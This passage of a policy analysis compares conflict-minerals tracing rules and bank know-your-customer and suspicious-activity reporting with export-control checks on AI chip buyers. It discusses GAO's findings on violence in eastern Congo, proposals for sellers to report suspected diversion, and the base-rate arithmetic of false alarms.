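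Mineral-sourcing checks have had mixed results. GAO estimated from a sample of 100 filings that 63 percent of companies reached a preliminary conclusion about their minerals' origin in 2023, up from 49 percent in 2015. Of those that then investigated further, 62 percent could not determine the source. Smugglers also got minerals from unapproved mines into the most widely used tracing scheme by having them tagged as coming from approved mines. Chip sellers have an advantage because a GPU has a built-in key that is much harder to fake than a tag on a sack of ore.

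### What happened in eastern Congo

Congress hoped that reducing the money made from minerals would reduce fighting. To test this, GAO compared the parts of eastern Congo that the law was likely to affect most with less affected areas, using monthly data from July 2004 to December 2022. It adjusted for mineral prices, earlier violence and other differences between places.

GAO found no evidence that the law had reduced violence. In the average affected area with gold mines, it associated the law with a 43 to 95 percent rise in the chance of a violent event in any given month. One likely reason is that armed groups had more reason to fight over gold, which is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals. The SEC disputed some of the findings, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change them.

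Two academic studies that GAO cites also found harm. One, published in 2023, found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016. It also found that employment at tantalum, tin and tungsten mines fell by 42 to 51 percent, which may have pushed some miners into armed groups. The other, from 2017, found more looting and more violence against civilians. However, Congo's president banned mining in three provinces shortly after the law passed, and GAO used the area of the ban to help define which places were most affected. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the law from those of the ban.

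Stricter checks on servers could likewise push smugglers toward whatever is hardest to trace, such as small orders through minor distributors. Honest buyers could lose their supply if sellers leave a whole region, just as many miners lost their work when mineral buyers left theirs. Sellers should give refused buyers a way to prove they are honest, and regulators should track where smuggling moves.

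The minerals rule is still in force but weakly enforced. SEC staff said in 2017 that they would not recommend action against companies that left their further investigations out of their disclosures, and Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that this relief continues. Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026) reports that two senior House Republicans asked the president in June to end, narrow or waive the rule. They put the cost to companies at $709 million and six million staff hours. NAM, which represents US manufacturers, also wants the rule to end.

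### Which parts would suit AI chips

| Element | In the older systems | For AI chips now | Difficulty in copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and owners | Banks must identify both | BIS mostly recommends checks, but ownership can decide whether a sale needs a licence | Smugglers can use nominees |
| Risk tiers | Banks must look harder at risky customers | BIS recommends more checks for new buyers and some countries | Sellers may drop whole groups of buyers |
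| Monitoring | Banks see payments as they happen | Nvidia's software covers some customers | The seller needs the buyer's cooperation |
| Duty to report suspicions | Banks must report | Usually voluntary | Sellers may report too much |
| Protection for reporting | Customers can't sue over a bank's report | The EAR have no comparable protection | Congress would probably have to act |
| Supervision | Examiners inspect banks regularly | BIS investigates cases and inspects some buyers | BIS has few staff |
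| Audits at choke points | Auditors visit smelters | Sellers inspect some customers, with no common scheme | Chips spread out after the choke point |

Mineral buyers trace a material back to its origin, but chip sellers need to know where their products will go. A smelter audit can cover ore from many mines, whereas chips spread out through server makers and distributors after leaving Nvidia. An audit of Supermicro or Dell could show whether the company checks its buyers, but not where each server is now. The closest equivalent to a smelter audit would be an inspection of a large data centre, with the results shared among all its suppliers.

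Banks also have more control after the first transaction. They can block a suspicious payment, whereas a server maker can't recall a server that has left Malaysia. Copying a bank's initial checks without some form of later monitoring would therefore leave out much of what makes the bank system useful.

### A duty to report, with protection

Banks' duty to report suspicions is probably the most useful rule to copy. Sellers of AI chips can usually refuse a buyer without telling BIS, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, so BIS may not learn of the buyer until another seller has shipped it servers.

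A rule could require sellers to report to BIS when they refuse or block a buyer because they suspect diversion, or when they can't establish who owns the buyer of a large order. BIS could then warn other sellers or inspect the site. Since 2023, BIS has offered companies that give useful tips about others some credit in any future penalty case of their own, but that gives little incentive to a distributor that doesn't expect to face one.

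Protection from lawsuits matters because a refused buyer might sue over an accusation that turns out to be wrong. It should cover warnings to other sellers as well as reports to BIS. Egan and Heim note that competition law may limit information-sharing between rival cloud companies, and recommend official guidance on what is allowed. Nvidia and its server makers would need similar guidance.

The protection should not excuse the seller's own violations, so a company that reports a buyer and then ships to it anyway should not get a lighter penalty.

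Too many reports would be a problem, since a seller that fears being fined for not reporting may report every buyer. BIS could limit this by defining clearly what should trigger a report and telling sellers which kinds of report have been useful.

### Proposals to copy the bank rules

In October 2023, when Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad without restriction, Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for cloud companies. Providers would have to identify each customer, and that customer's owners, if the customer used enough computing power to train a model as large as the leading ones of the time. They would report customers that showed warning signs on a government list, such as unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern.

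They preferred this to banning Chinese customers, partly because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can take back an exported chip. They expected the cost to be low because only a handful of customers would cross the threshold. They also warned that customers might split a project among several providers to stay below the threshold, much as people split cash deposits to avoid bank reporting.

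The US government has since taken up parts of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report some who train large AI models. The H200 licence terms and the November 2026 rule also make sellers consider who rents the hardware. A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers who report export violations. That could help when a company ignores its staff, but it would not require the company to report.

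### Why most flagged buyers would be honest

Even an accurate check produces many false alarms when few buyers are dishonest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 buyers divert chips, and a check catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would miss 10 diverters and flag the other 90, along with 495 honest companies, so only about 15 percent of the flagged buyers would be diverting chips.

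If sellers refused everyone the check flagged, they would turn away more than five honest buyers for every diverter. It would be better to investigate the flagged buyers further. Visiting all 585 at $10,000 each would cost $5.85 million, compared with $100 million for visiting all 10,000 buyers. If the visits were as accurate as the first check and their mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, 81 diverters and about 25 honest companies would remain under suspicion. In practice the mistakes may well overlap, because a smuggler who forges convincing papers may also set up convincing dummy servers.

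BIS could also handle 585 reports a year, little more than 1 percent of the number of licence applications it processed in 2024, but nowhere near the millions that banks file.

Suppose instead that a seller has only 200 buyers, each ordering $50 million of servers, and 1 percent of them are diverters. The same check would flag about 12 companies, of whom roughly two would be diverters. The proportion of false alarms is no better, but the seller can afford to investigate every flagged company thoroughly. Twelve visits would cost $120,000, or 0.02 percent of the value of the flagged companies' orders.

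Missing a large diverter also does much more damage than missing a small one, so the seller should accept more false alarms when checking large buyers. A stricter check might catch 99 percent of diverters but wrongly flag 20 percent of honest buyers. It would flag nearly 2,100 of 10,000 small buyers, who would be very expensive to investigate. It would flag about 42 of the 200 large buyers, and the seller could visit them all for $420,000.
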